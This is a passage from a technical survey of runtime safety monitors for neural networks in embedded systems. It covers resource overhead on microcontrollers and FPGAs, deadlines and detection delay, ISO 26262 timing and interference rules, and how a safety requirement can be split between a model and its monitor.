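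| Design | Images per second | Detector's image | Monitor's image | Processor busy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4 | 192 × 192 | – | 92.5% | 0.634 |
| Detector and monitor | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92.3% | 0.210 |
| Detector and monitor | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66.5% | 0.274 |
| Detector and monitor | 5 | – | – | No feasible design | – |

At four images per second, the detector's input images had 31 per cent fewer pixels, and the calculated risk fell by two thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210. The paper reports the absolute difference between these values as a "42.3% risk reduction". The monitor that reconstructs images always performed worse than the one that only compresses them, because it often finished too late. At three images per second, there was time for the detector to process a much larger image, but this did not reduce the risk further.

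The reduction depends heavily on the risk model. A system that braked on every image would never miss an obstacle, so its risk would equal the share of images without one. Yuhas and Easwaran count any visible vehicle or pedestrian as an obstacle, so this share may be low on busy simulated streets. Because they do not report the share, the result does not show how much better the new design is than braking more often. They report that unnecessary braking accounted for most of the remaining risk.

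The calculation also assumes that the two networks' results are independent whenever both finish on time. This understates the benefit if the monitor raises more alarms in the heavy rain that causes the detector to fail, and overstates it if both networks tend to fail on the same images. Eight of the ten rain levels were above the limit for familiar images, so a car in a drier climate would gain less from the monitor, while its detector would still lose pixels.

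### Ensembles on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers have even less room for a second network. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) introduces a small ensemble and compares it with two larger ones on two boards. The larger board has 2 MB of flash and 512 KB of RAM, and typically draws 285 mW. The smaller has 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of RAM, and typically draws 25 mW.

A monitor can avoid running several complete networks by using early exits, which are small classifiers attached to intermediate layers. A single pass then produces several predictions, which the monitor can average. However, the early predictions are poor without additional layers. In a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 84 per cent accuracy, two simple early exits reached only 60 and 71 per cent. An existing early-exit ensemble corrects this by adding layers with 397,000 parameters.

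Ghanathe and Wilton use early exits only during training. They attach several small classifiers to the end of the network and pair each one with an early exit. Before every batch of training images, they copy one layer's weights from each early exit to its paired classifier, so that the classifiers learn to differ from each other as the early exits do. They remove the early exits after training, and the remaining extra classifiers add only 8,200 parameters.

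On the larger board, this ensemble took 31 per cent less time than the early-exit ensemble and 47 per cent less than an ensemble of two separate networks, so it took roughly 6 per cent longer than one network would. Neither of the larger ensembles for CIFAR-10 fitted on the smaller board. The early-exit ensemble also needed the most working memory, because the device has to keep large intermediate results for the early classifiers.

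Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, avoid additional classifiers altogether. Their monitor stores a short history and checks whether the network's internal values, probabilities and labels change abruptly from one input to the next. For a history of W inputs, the memory is

W · (d + C),

where d is the number of internal values and C the number of classes. With 16 inputs, 32 internal values and ten classes, this comes to 672 bytes at one byte per number. The monitor only compares the current input with those one, two and four steps earlier, so a history of four would be enough for these comparisons.

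The next table shows how well each method ranked correct results above errors, measured by AUC on a mixture of normal and damaged inputs.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Spoken words | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 version on the smaller board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the ordinary network | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Fits |
| Separate networks | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.9 KB too large |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 270 KB too large |
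| Ghanathe and Wilton | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 | Fits |
| Lamaakal and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Fits |

The separate networks exceeded the limit by less than 1 per cent of the board's flash, so slightly smaller networks would probably have fitted. They would still take about twice as long to run as one network. If a battery-powered sensor uses most of its energy to run the networks, its battery would last about half as long as with one network.

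On spoken words and CIFAR-10, none of the methods had an AUC more than 0.03 above that of the ordinary network's confidence score, which adds almost no overhead. On handwritten digits, however, the ordinary network's AUC was clearly lower, and when the unfamiliar images showed items of clothing, its published AUC was 0.07. This would mean that the network was nearly always more confident about the clothing than about digits it had classified correctly. Ghanathe and Wilton's ensemble reached 0.84. Developers should therefore test the confidence score first and use memory for an ensemble only if that score fails on their own data.

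The savings that Lamaakal and colleagues claim are uncertain. They report that, on the larger board, their method takes 43 per cent less time than an early-exit ensemble for spoken words and 29 per cent less for CIFAR-10, but elsewhere they give 27 per cent. Their detection figures for all the earlier methods are identical to Ghanathe and Wilton's, so they probably did not measure those methods again. The image collections also consist of unrelated pictures whose labels change constantly from one to the next, so a monitor that looks for abrupt changes needs a test on continuous video.

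Embedded boards with graphics processors can hold larger detectors, but the fastest detectors may be of little use. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compares detectors for industrial inspection that have to learn new products in sequence. The fastest method on a Raspberry Pi took 60.7 ms per image on a Jetson board, but its detection was close to chance. Another took 34.7 ms on the Jetson, but its detection deteriorated sharply as it learned new products. Two methods that still detected faults took 91.6 and 119 ms, and another did not fit in the graphics memory.

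### A range check in dedicated logic

The overhead formulas suggest that almost any device has the resources to run range checks. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built one on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits engineers can configure. They are mainly concerned with networks that still give confident answers after a memory fault or an attack has changed their stored weights.

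The monitor checks eight numbers for each image:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean and the share of zeros in the first layer's output
- the largest value in a later layer
- the highest softmax value, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of all the softmax values

For each predicted class, the monitor has a lower and an upper limit for every number, learned from 50,000 normal results. It flags a result if any number is outside its limits. Sateesan and Dushku wanted at most 1 per cent false alarms, so they divided that rate among the 16 limits, as the union bound suggests.

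The circuit compares each number with all 20 limits for the ten classes at once. Each comparison produces one bit that records whether the number is above the limit, so the eight numbers produce a pattern of 160 bits. Every class has a stored pattern that specifies which bits must be 1, which must be 0 and which do not matter, so checking a result only requires comparing bits.

The memory requirement follows from this design. The limits take 8 · 20 · 16 = 2,560 bits, and the ten class patterns take 10 · 160 · 2 = 3,200, because each position needs a second bit to record whether it matters. The total is 5,760 bits, or 720 bytes. For d numbers and C classes, the general formula is

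32 · d · C + 4 · d · C².

The second term grows with the square of the number of classes, so a network with 100 classes would need 60 times as much memory as one with ten. A simpler circuit could load only the predicted class's limits and compare the eight numbers with them. It would not need the patterns, but it would need extra logic to select the limits.

The monitor uses 7.02 per cent of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small circuits that carry out its logic, and none of its larger memory blocks or multipliers. It decides in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its maximum speed. The design software estimates its power at 151 mW, of which 47 mW comes from the circuit's activity. This total is very little for a car, but six times the typical power of the smaller microcontroller board in Ghanathe and Wilton's tests.

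These figures exclude the calculation of the eight numbers. In the prototype, an ARM processor on the same chip runs the network, calculates the numbers and sends them to the monitor. Sateesan and Dushku propose calculating them with small circuits that would handle one value per clock cycle. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the mean and standard deviation of the input alone would take thousands of cycles. Much of this could happen while the network is running, but nobody has yet measured the time, area or power of the complete monitor.

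The detection tests covered between 1 and 500 random bit flips in the weights of a CIFAR-10 network with about 600,000 parameters, as well as unfamiliar and deliberately altered images.

| Test | Results flagged |
|---|---|
| Undamaged network, normal images | 1.03% |
| Weight faults that left accuracy unchanged | 1.0 to 1.1% |
| Weight faults that cut accuracy by 50 to 74 percentage points | 66.5 to 100% |
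| Photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) | 13.6% |
| Images with severely altered contrast | 76.2% |
| Images with severe artificial fog | 15.3% |
| Successful attacks with two standard methods | 1.3% and 16.1% |

With 32-bit weights, ten of the 18 damaged networks became much less accurate, and the monitor flagged 88.1 per cent of their results on average. Such faults persist, so the monitor can wait for several flags before raising an alarm and would soon find even the least visible fault. But the 18 networks came from only three sequences of flips, in which each network kept the damage of the one before, so they provide less evidence than 18 separate faults would.

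When Sateesan and Dushku stored the weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, even 500 random bit flips barely affected accuracy, because a flipped bit cannot turn a small integer weight into an enormous one. Developers who quantise a network to integers to save memory may therefore have little need for protection against random weight faults. Targeted attacks could still do damage, but Sateesan and Dushku didn't test them. With 8-bit floating-point weights, all five harmful cases involved a weight that was no longer a valid number, which a much simpler check could find.

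The monitor is also not designed to catch an undamaged network's ordinary errors. The undamaged network was wrong on 16 per cent of its test images, while the monitor flagged 1.03 per cent of results. Even if every flagged result had been an error, the monitor would have caught only about 6 per cent of the network's errors.

Using more features did not solve the problem with unfamiliar images. A monitor that used the Mahalanobis distance instead of separate ranges detected 4.9 per cent of the house numbers with the eight features and 5.4 per cent with 232. The entropy of the softmax values had an AUC of 0.836 for house numbers but detected only 2.8 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

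Saving resources by representing a monitor's limits less precisely can ruin detection. An earlier version of this monitor rounded its limits outwards to the nearest of several equally spaced values. For one weight fault that cut accuracy by 49.6 percentage points, the rounding reduced the share of flagged results from 66.6 to 2.0 per cent. In the final version, the bit patterns gave the same decisions as the original numbers in every test. Developers who quantise a monitor should compare its decisions with those of the original at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

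Checksums on the weights are another way to detect memory faults. They can find a changed weight whether or not it affects the results, and the system can then reload the network. Sateesan and Dushku consider their monitor more suitable where recovery is difficult, as on a satellite, because it seldom flags harmless changes.

### Separate or shared hardware

A separate monitoring chip leaves the model's processor free and can keep running when that processor is overloaded, but it adds parts, power consumption and a data connection. The amount of data sent over this connection depends on the monitor. The eight numbers in TERMon take 16 bytes per image. An autoencoder needs the image itself, and a 640 by 480 pixel colour camera recording 30 images a second produces about 28 MB a second.

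Moving range checks and limits on the confidence score to a separate chip saves little computation, since they add almost nothing to the model's own work. The reason to move them would be to protect them from faults on the main processor. TERMon's logic only partly achieves this, because it gets its eight numbers from the processor that runs the network. If the processor sends wrong numbers, the monitor may accept a wrong result. Sateesan and Dushku exclude faults in the extraction of those numbers from their tests.

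An autoencoder or similar input monitor benefits more from running on a second processor. It can take images directly from the camera, so it does not depend on the model's processor, and the object detector can keep its full image size. But the second processor must be fast enough to run another neural network, and a slow connection can reduce the benefit. In the 2022 tests, the Coral accelerator's response times varied widely when the detector was split into several programs, and Yuhas and colleagues believe its USB connection to the Raspberry Pi made this worse.

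If the budget does not allow a second processor, engineers can run a computationally demanding monitor on every fifth image. This reduces its average computation and energy by 80 per cent, but not its memory or the time each run takes. The monitor can still detect rain or a dirty lens, because these last for many images, but it would miss most errors that affect only a single image.

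## Deadlines, detection delay and interference with the model

A monitor can stay within its average processing budget and still make the object detector's results arrive too late for the braking function to use.

### Period, deadline and response time

Four quantities describe the timing of a program that processes camera images:

- The period is the time between one image and the next. At 30 frames a second it is 33 ms.
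- The deadline is the latest time after an image arrives at which the system can still use the result. In the examples below, it equals the period.
- The worst-case execution time is the longest the program can take for one image when it has the processor to itself.
- The response time runs from the arrival of the image to the result. It includes any time the program spends waiting for other programs.

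The response time has to stay within the deadline for every image, so an average is a poor guide. *Demo Abstract* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) timed the software on a small robot that drives around a model town. The lane-following program, running alone, took 40.1 ms on average but 134.3 ms at worst, and a longer test might have included an even slower run.

Percentiles have a similar weakness. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes two conditions for accepting a device, one of which is that its 99th-percentile latency stays within a 100 ms period. A device that produces ten results a second could meet that condition and still deliver a late result every ten seconds on average.

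### Before, beside or after the model

Let M be the model's worst-case execution time and V the monitor's. The table shows three placements for a model that takes 22 ms and a monitor that takes 8 ms, with a deadline of 33 ms.

| Placement | Response time | Checked result ready | Time to spare | Rejection known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | V + M | 30 ms | 3 ms | 8 ms |
| Beside it, on a second processor | max(V, M) | 22 ms | 11 ms | 8 ms |
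| After the model | M + V | 30 ms | 3 ms | 30 ms |

A monitor that examines only the image can run in any of the three places, but one that checks the model's internal values or detections can run only after the model has computed them. Range checks take so little time that their placement hardly affects the total, so the 8 ms here is for a monitor that runs its own small neural network.

If the monitor runs first, the system can skip the model after a rejection and start the fallback 22 ms sooner than if the monitor runs last. But accepted images still take 30 ms, so engineers have to plan for that time. Running the monitor in parallel with the model is fastest, but the formula doesn't include the time to copy the image to the second processor.

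### Contention on a shared processor

Starting both programs together saves no time if they share one processor. The processor switches between them, and the later one still finishes after 30 ms because the total work is the same.

That leaves 3 ms for everything else. Suppose the camera software interrupts both programs for 1 ms every 10 ms, starting when the image arrives. The response time R then satisfies

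R = V + M + 1 ms · ⌈R / 10 ms⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three interruptions fall within the first 30 ms and extend the response time to 33 ms. The extension makes room for a fourth interruption, so the result is ready after 34 ms and misses the deadline.

Programs on separate processors can also delay each other. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* points out that the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super board compete for the same memory bus. If this competition slows both the model and its monitor by 15 per cent, a monitor on a separate processor still meets the deadline, with a response time of 25.3 ms. With the monitor on the model's own processor, the same slowdown would raise the response time to 34.5 ms and miss the deadline. That arrangement has only 3 ms to spare, so it can tolerate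 a slowdown of no more than about 10 per cent.

### Measured slowdowns

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested ways of sharing one GPU between neural networks, including Green Contexts, which reserves some of the GPU's computing units for each program. They searched for the highest rate at which each network could process thousands of images without a late result, first with the whole GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano and then with half of it. The times in the table are calculated from those rates.

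| Network | Images per second, whole GPU | Images per second, half the GPU | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 33 | 18 | 30 ms → 56 ms |
| ConvNeXt Base | 58 | 35 | 17 ms → 29 ms |
| ResNet18 | 127 | 70 | 8 ms → 14 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 134 | 79 | 7 ms → 13 ms |

All six networks in the study took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long on half the GPU. The largest needed the whole GPU to keep up with a camera at 30 frames a second. The Orin Nano has eight computing units and the smallest partition takes four, so even a monitor that needs a tenth of the GPU would take half of it from the model.

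The partitions also failed to guarantee timing. When two networks ran at once, the board approached its power limit of about 20 W and the GPU's clock at times dropped to nearly half its maximum speed, which made results late in both partitions. Late results were far rarer when Martín and colleagues repeated the test on a Jetson AGX Orin, which has a higher power limit, using partitions of the same size and the same clock speed. Timing the monitor and the model separately would miss this effect, so engineers need to test them together at full load in the product's power mode. Each test ran two copies of the same network, and a lighter monitor might draw less power and disturb the model less.

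In their 2023 braking study, Yuhas and Easwaran had to run the monitor and the object detector one after the other, because their older board, the Jetson Nano, did not support Nvidia's service for running several programs on the GPU at once. They always started the monitor first, because the detector occupied the GPU for nearly the whole 250 ms period and a monitor that started second would rarely have had a chance to run.

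In the 2022 robot test, the monitor, the object detector and the lane follower ran together on a board with 2 GB of memory. The monitor took about 53 ms on average when the researchers timed the candidate designs, but with the other programs running, its response time rose to several hundred milliseconds, though it stayed below 800 ms. The object detector, which took 163.4 ms alone, slowed the most. Yuhas and Easwaran again suspect that the board ran short of memory. The robot still stopped in time, but a car at 20 m/s would cover 16 m in 800 ms.

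Ordinary software on the main processor can also delay a network that runs on the GPU. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) reports that a network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other programs competed for its processor core. It still missed 18,937 when it ran on a powerful GPU, probably because a program on the busy core had to start each calculation. Real-time priority, which lets a program run ahead of ordinary ones, solved the problem.

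Another remedy is to let the GPU start its own calculations. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that this reduced the variation in finishing times by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image networks. The method removes delays caused by logging and health monitoring on the main processor, but programs on the GPU can still compete for memory.

A scheduler can also decide which network runs next. *DARIS* (2025) presents a GPU scheduler with two priority levels, and engineers could give the monitor the higher one. However, the scheduler is meant for tasks that tolerate an occasional late result. It is designed to minimise the share of missed deadlines, but some may still be missed.

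### From response time to detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault or unsafe condition to the alarm. A monitor that processes each image quickly can still raise the alarm late if its rule requires several flagged frames. Twelve frames at 30 frames a second take 400 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 8 m.

The worst case is slightly longer. If the lens becomes blocked just after the camera has taken an image, the first affected image arrives one period later. For a rule that needs n flagged frames in a row, with period T and response time R, the longest delay is

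n · T + R,

provided that the monitor flags every affected frame. With twelve frames and a response time of 30 ms, this gives 430 ms, or 8.6 m. Halving the response time would save 0.3 m, while reducing the rule to six frames would save 4 m. A frame that the monitor fails to flag makes the delay longer still.

Yuhas and colleagues use distance to explain why response time matters: at 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m during a 1 s check and 2.8 m during a 100 ms check. One of their detectors combines the results of the last 20 frames, which span one second at 20 frames a second. A strong signal can trigger the alarm before all 20 frames show the problem, but a weak one may need most of that second, however quickly the detector processes each frame. Similarly, R2U2 takes ten seconds to detect a violation of its ten-second rule for the runway system on any processor.

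### The fault-tolerant time interval

The time available for an alarm depends on how soon the fault could cause harm. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls this the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) and defines it as the time from when a fault occurs to the earliest hazardous event that could follow if no safety mechanism acted. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) gives a similar definition, adapted from the standard. A faster monitor therefore uses up less of the FTTI but doesn't change its length.

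*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect the fault plus the time to react and reach a safe state must be less than the FTTI. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) lists the transition to the safe state as a separate part, which gives

detection + reaction + transition < FTTI.

Suppose the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) for a failed pedestrian detector is 1 s. The alarm takes up to 430 ms, the software needs 70 ms to process it, and the braking function needs 300 ms to switch to radar. The total is 800 ms, leaving 200 ms to spare. If the processing and switching times stayed the same, the alarm rule could wait for at most 17 frames. A rule that needed 24 frames would bring the total to 1.2 s, and the car could reach the pedestrian before the switch was complete.

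The available time depends on the safety requirement. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) gives each safety goal its own FTTI and requires the switch to the fallback to finish within it. The choice of safe state affects the transition time. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) gives two examples of safe states for cars: the driver has taken over, or the car has stopped in a safe place. If the driver needs several seconds to take over, handing over cannot be the only response to a hazard that may occur within 1 s.

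*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that stopping at once can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. For such a robot, the transition must allow time to put the load down or reach a stable posture.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such limitations. Engineers can still use the same calculation in this case, counting from when the fog makes the detector unreliable.

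Tests of a real device should measure the full delay from sensor input to the device's response. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) divides a robot's stopping time into three parts: the time from image capture to the start of the monitor, the monitor's execution time, and the time from the monitor's result until the motors stop. Yuhas and Easwaran later reported that the monitor in that study missed its timing constraints and did not always stop the robot in time.

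### When the verdict is late

If the monitor misses the deadline, the system can withhold the model's result, release it unchecked or reuse the monitor's last verdict. Each choice changes the monitor's effective error rates. For the table, the monitor is assumed to be late for 2 per cent of images and, when on time, to reject 75 per cent of incorrect results and 5 per cent of correct ones.

| Response to a late verdict | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected |
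|---|---|---|
| Withhold the result | 75.5% | 6.9% |
| Release it unchecked | 73.5% | 4.9% |

At 30 frames a second, a monitor that is late on 2 per cent of frames produces 2,160 late verdicts an hour. Withholding the model's results for those frames catches a few more errors but discards many more correct results. This is safer only if the fallback can manage without the withheld results.

Reusing the last verdict keeps the rates close to 75 and 5 per cent as long as the scene barely changes. It is riskier when a pedestrian has just stepped into the road, because the old verdict is based on an image without the pedestrian. Engineers can limit the risk by setting a maximum age for the verdict, such as two frames, after which the system withholds the result or starts the fallback. If the verdict applies to an individual box, the system also has to match that box with the same object in the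 next image.

The calculation assumes that late verdicts are spread evenly over all images, but they may cluster in difficult scenes. Yuhas and Easwaran note that their object detector takes longer when it finds more boxes, because it has to choose the best box for each object. A monitor that runs after the detector would then start later on a crowded street, and it would also have more work if it checks each box separately.

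In the 2023 study, a late verdict triggers no braking, so the car relies on the object detector alone. This design is partly meant to avoid unnecessary braking, and the study reports that more missed deadlines can reduce the false-alarm rate. A monitor that is often late may therefore appear to have improved, so its published rates mean little without the share of late verdicts.

The researchers estimated the share of late results from response times on 1,000 images. Even if no result in a test of this size is late, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would be 43 late results an hour at four images a second.

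A late rejection can't stop the braking function from using the current result, but it can still make the car slow down. However, letting every late check finish can create a backlog. If the monitor and the model together take 35 ms per image and a new image arrives every 33.3 ms, the system falls another 1.7 ms behind with each image, and after 20 images it is a full image behind. Yuhas and Easwaran avoid this by terminating any run that reaches its deadline.

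### Checking only some of the frames

Engineers who run the monitor on every kth frame also increase the detection delay. For a rule that needs n flagged checks, the longest delay becomes

n · k · T + R.

| Frames checked | Flagged checks needed | Longest delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 1 | 63 ms | 1.3 m |
| Every fifth frame | 1 | 197 ms | 3.9 m |
| Every frame | 12 | 430 ms | 8.6 m |
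| Every fifth frame | 3 | 530 ms | 10.6 m |
| Every fifth frame | 12 | 2,030 ms | 40.6 m |

Keeping the twelve-flag rule would make the delay almost five times as long. A three-flag rule would span about as much time as the original rule, but engineers would have to measure its false-alarm rate again.

Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines the standard's diagnostic test interval as the time between runs of a safety mechanism's online tests. For a monitor that runs on every fifth frame, this interval is 167 ms, and the FTTI must also accommodate it.

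If the monitor shares the model's processor, each frame it checks still takes 30 ms. Engineers can instead spread one long check over several periods. A 40 ms check does not fit into the 11 ms that the model leaves free in each period, but it can run as five 8 ms pieces, one per period. The verdict then arrives about 163 ms after the image, too late for a veto but perhaps soon enough to detect a dirty lens. This works only if the processor can pause the monitor between pieces.

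Each run may also take longer when runs are less frequent. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, one network took 88.8 microseconds per run at 1,000 runs a second and 228 microseconds at 400 runs a second, because the processor core slowed down under the lighter load. Developers should therefore time the monitor at its intended rate.

### Freedom from interference

The monitor needs protection from the model's faults as well as enough time to run. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Software without safety requirements is labelled QM, for quality management, which is not an ASIL under the standard. A carmaker might assign ASIL B to the monitor and QM to the neural network beside it.

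AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, summarises the rule that developers who mix software with different safety ratings must either build all of it to the highest level present or ensure freedom from interference. Freedom from interference means that faults in the lower-rated software cannot make the higher-rated software fail. The first option would require ASIL B evidence for the network and all the software that runs it, which is difficult for a function learned from data, so carmakers have a strong reason to choose the second.

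TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) lists three types of interference in the standard: timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information. The table gives an example of each for a monitor and a network on the same computer.

| Type | How the network could disable the monitor | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | It occupies the processor until the monitor's deadline has passed | Reserved processor time, and a watchdog that reacts to a missing verdict |
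| Memory | A software error overwrites the alarm threshold with a value that accepts everything | Separate memory partitions |
| Exchange of information | It keeps sending the internal values of an old image | A counter and a checksum in every message |

A memory partition is a region of memory that other programs cannot change, because the operating system and the processor's memory protection block their writes. Without partitions, the faulty threshold in the table could go unnoticed, because the monitor would still deliver its verdicts on time. AUTOSAR's operating system provides memory partitions and limits on execution time, but AUTOSAR warns that using these mechanisms does not by itself make a system safe or compliant with ISO 26262.

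A higher-rated component can also interfere with a lower-rated one. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* counts this as a violation, a broader reading than AUTOSAR's. This matters when a monitor delays the object detector, because the braking function depends on the detector's results even if the detector has no safety rating.

A static partitioning hypervisor, a layer of software that divides the computer when it starts, can provide stronger separation. *Jiao* (2026) describes one that gives each partition its own processor cores, memory region and devices. In the paper's robot tests, this isolation made the timing of a control program that ran 1,000 times a second noticeably more regular. The partitions may still share a memory bus, however, so a network that moves large amounts of data may slow the monitor down. Green Contexts have the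 same limitation on the GPU, since they reserve computing units but no memory bandwidth.

Some chips have a separate section for safety functions. Texas Instruments describes a "safety island" in its Jacinto chips with its own voltage supply, clock and reset, which can keep working when the main part of the chip crashes. Such an island would suit range checks better than an autoencoder, which needs far more computation. If the monitor checks the network's internal values, a crash of the main part also cuts off its input. The software on the island must start the fallback when values stop arriving, because the last ones could still look normal.

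## Dividing the safety requirement and writing the monitor specification

The detection rate and deadline in a monitor's specification depend on how much of the system's safety rests on the monitor, and engineers disagree about how much should. Some want to assign the whole safety requirement to a simple monitor that they can verify thoroughly, so that the model needs no safety evidence of its own. Others divide the requirement and demand a low error rate from the model, so that the monitor can be lighter and reject fewer correct results.

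### A monitor that carries the whole duty

*ShieldNN* (2020) takes the first approach for vehicles with a learned controller. A filter receives the vehicle's state and the controller's proposed action, and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The filter is a neural network designed from equations for the vehicle's motion. It works with any controller, even one designed without regard to safety.

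*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) builds on the older Simplex architecture, in which a high-assurance safety controller runs beside the learned controller and takes over when it predicts a safety violation. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) uses a similar pair and lets the learned controller be a black box. This would suit a carmaker whose supplier does not disclose the network.

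An emergency brake that uses only radar shows how simple such a monitor can be. A car with speed v, reaction delay t and deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2a).

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance d is 19 m. A monitor that brakes whenever the radar reports an object closer than d is easy to test. But it also brakes for a drain cover, because it doesn't classify objects. To avoid that, it would have to recognise pedestrians, which is the network's task.

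*ShieldNN* does not have this problem because its vehicle only has to avoid a stationary disc of known size, and the filter receives the vehicle's state as an input. In a car, the pedestrian's position would come from the detector the monitor is supposed to check. The first approach therefore suits learned controllers better than learned perception, unless a second sensor can supply the missing information.

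A verified monitor can still fail if its assumptions are wrong. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 5 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 26 m, and a monitor that still uses the old value brakes 7 m too late. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports this kind of failure for a learned controller with a safety shield. When the researchers changed the vehicle but not the shield, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions across the tested range. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak but gave the controller more freedom when they were strong, and in that case the vehicle reached its goal more often.

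Even when a monitor has sole responsibility for safety, the system benefits from a better model, because the monitor's interventions can make it perform poorly. In the 2022 framework, the safety controller may easily sacrifice efficiency and comfort, and *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) warns that frequent switching between controllers can reduce performance further. Both try to reduce the number of interventions by improving the learned controller. The 2022 framework penalises it during training whenever the safety controller takes over, while the 2020 study turns the interventions into new training data.

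### Dividing the duty between model and monitor

Interviewee B, the function developer quoted in the first section, wanted the model and monitor to provide safety together. Bensalem and colleagues argue for a monitored network on different grounds. They doubt that a network alone can be free from serious failures, because its failures are too easy to find, but they think a monitored network could come with a statistical guarantee.

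Bensalem and colleagues contrast two views of safety. In the "binary" view, engineers establish a definite boundary and operate the system inside it, as with the radar brake's stopping distance. In the "probabilistic" view, engineers measure how likely a failure is. Bensalem and colleagues favour this view for complex systems with AI, and a requirement divided between model and monitor is usually probabilistic.

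If the model errs at rate e and the monitor misses a share m of those errors, the share of all inputs on which an error reaches the system is

residual hazard = e · m.

The share m is 1 minus the monitor's detection rate. The box monitor that Dario and colleagues tested missed about 80 per cent of the runway detector's errors. With that monitor, the detector's error rate would have to fall from 20.2 to 1.25 per cent to reduce the residual hazard to 1 per cent.

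The next table shows how a better model could ease the requirements on the monitor. It assumes that the monitor may accept an error on at most one input in 1,000. The false-alarm rates are for a hypothetical monitor whose scores are normally distributed for correct results. Scores for errors follow the same distribution, shifted upwards by 2.5 standard deviations.

| Model's error rate e | Largest m allowed | Monitor detection rate needed | Monitor false-alarm rate |
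|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 99% | 43% |
| 2% | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 80% | 4.9% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.6% |

Reducing the model's error rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent cuts the false-alarm rate by three quarters, because the monitor can use a more lenient threshold. It may also let engineers choose a monitor with less overhead, if one exists that catches 80 per cent of the errors. With a 10 per cent error rate, the monitor would have to discard nearly half of the correct results, so few systems could rely on it alone to meet the safety requirement.

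Dividing the safety requirement does not reduce the test data needed to verify it as a whole. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most one input in 1,000 is an accepted error, a team needs about 3,000 independent labelled inputs with no accepted errors. If any accepted errors occur, it needs more inputs.

### Measuring m on the model's own errors

The table assumes that the monitor separates errors from correct results equally well for every model. But retraining may remove the errors that the monitor catches easily and leave those that are harder to catch. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that a training step could even make the vehicle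 as a whole less safe while making the controller's behaviour safer.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a monitor catches 95 per cent of a pedestrian detector's errors on dark images and 20 per cent of its errors on half-hidden pedestrians. The table gives the errors in 10,000 images for the original detector and two possible results of retraining.

| Detector | Errors on dark images | Errors on half-hidden pedestrians | e | m | e · m |
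|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 40 | 2.0% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Retrained, result A | 20 | 40 | 0.6% | 55% | 0.33% |
| Retrained, result B | 20 | 70 | 0.9% | 63% | 0.57% |

If the team kept the old value of m for result A, it would calculate a residual hazard of 0.12 per cent, about a third of the true figure. In result B, the detector makes less than half as many errors as the original, but more of them reach the braking function.

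A team makes the same mistake if it measures m on artificially blurred images or unfamiliar objects and multiplies it by the detector's error rate on ordinary streets. The two numbers refer to different errors, so their product is not a meaningful rate for the car.

The model and its monitor may also fail for the same reason. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the ML component and predicts the safety risk of the component's output. If a reflection on the windscreen hides a pedestrian from the camera, neither the component nor the monitor receives the information it needs. Separate hardware only partly solves this, since redundant parts may still share software, communication, calibration or power, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out.

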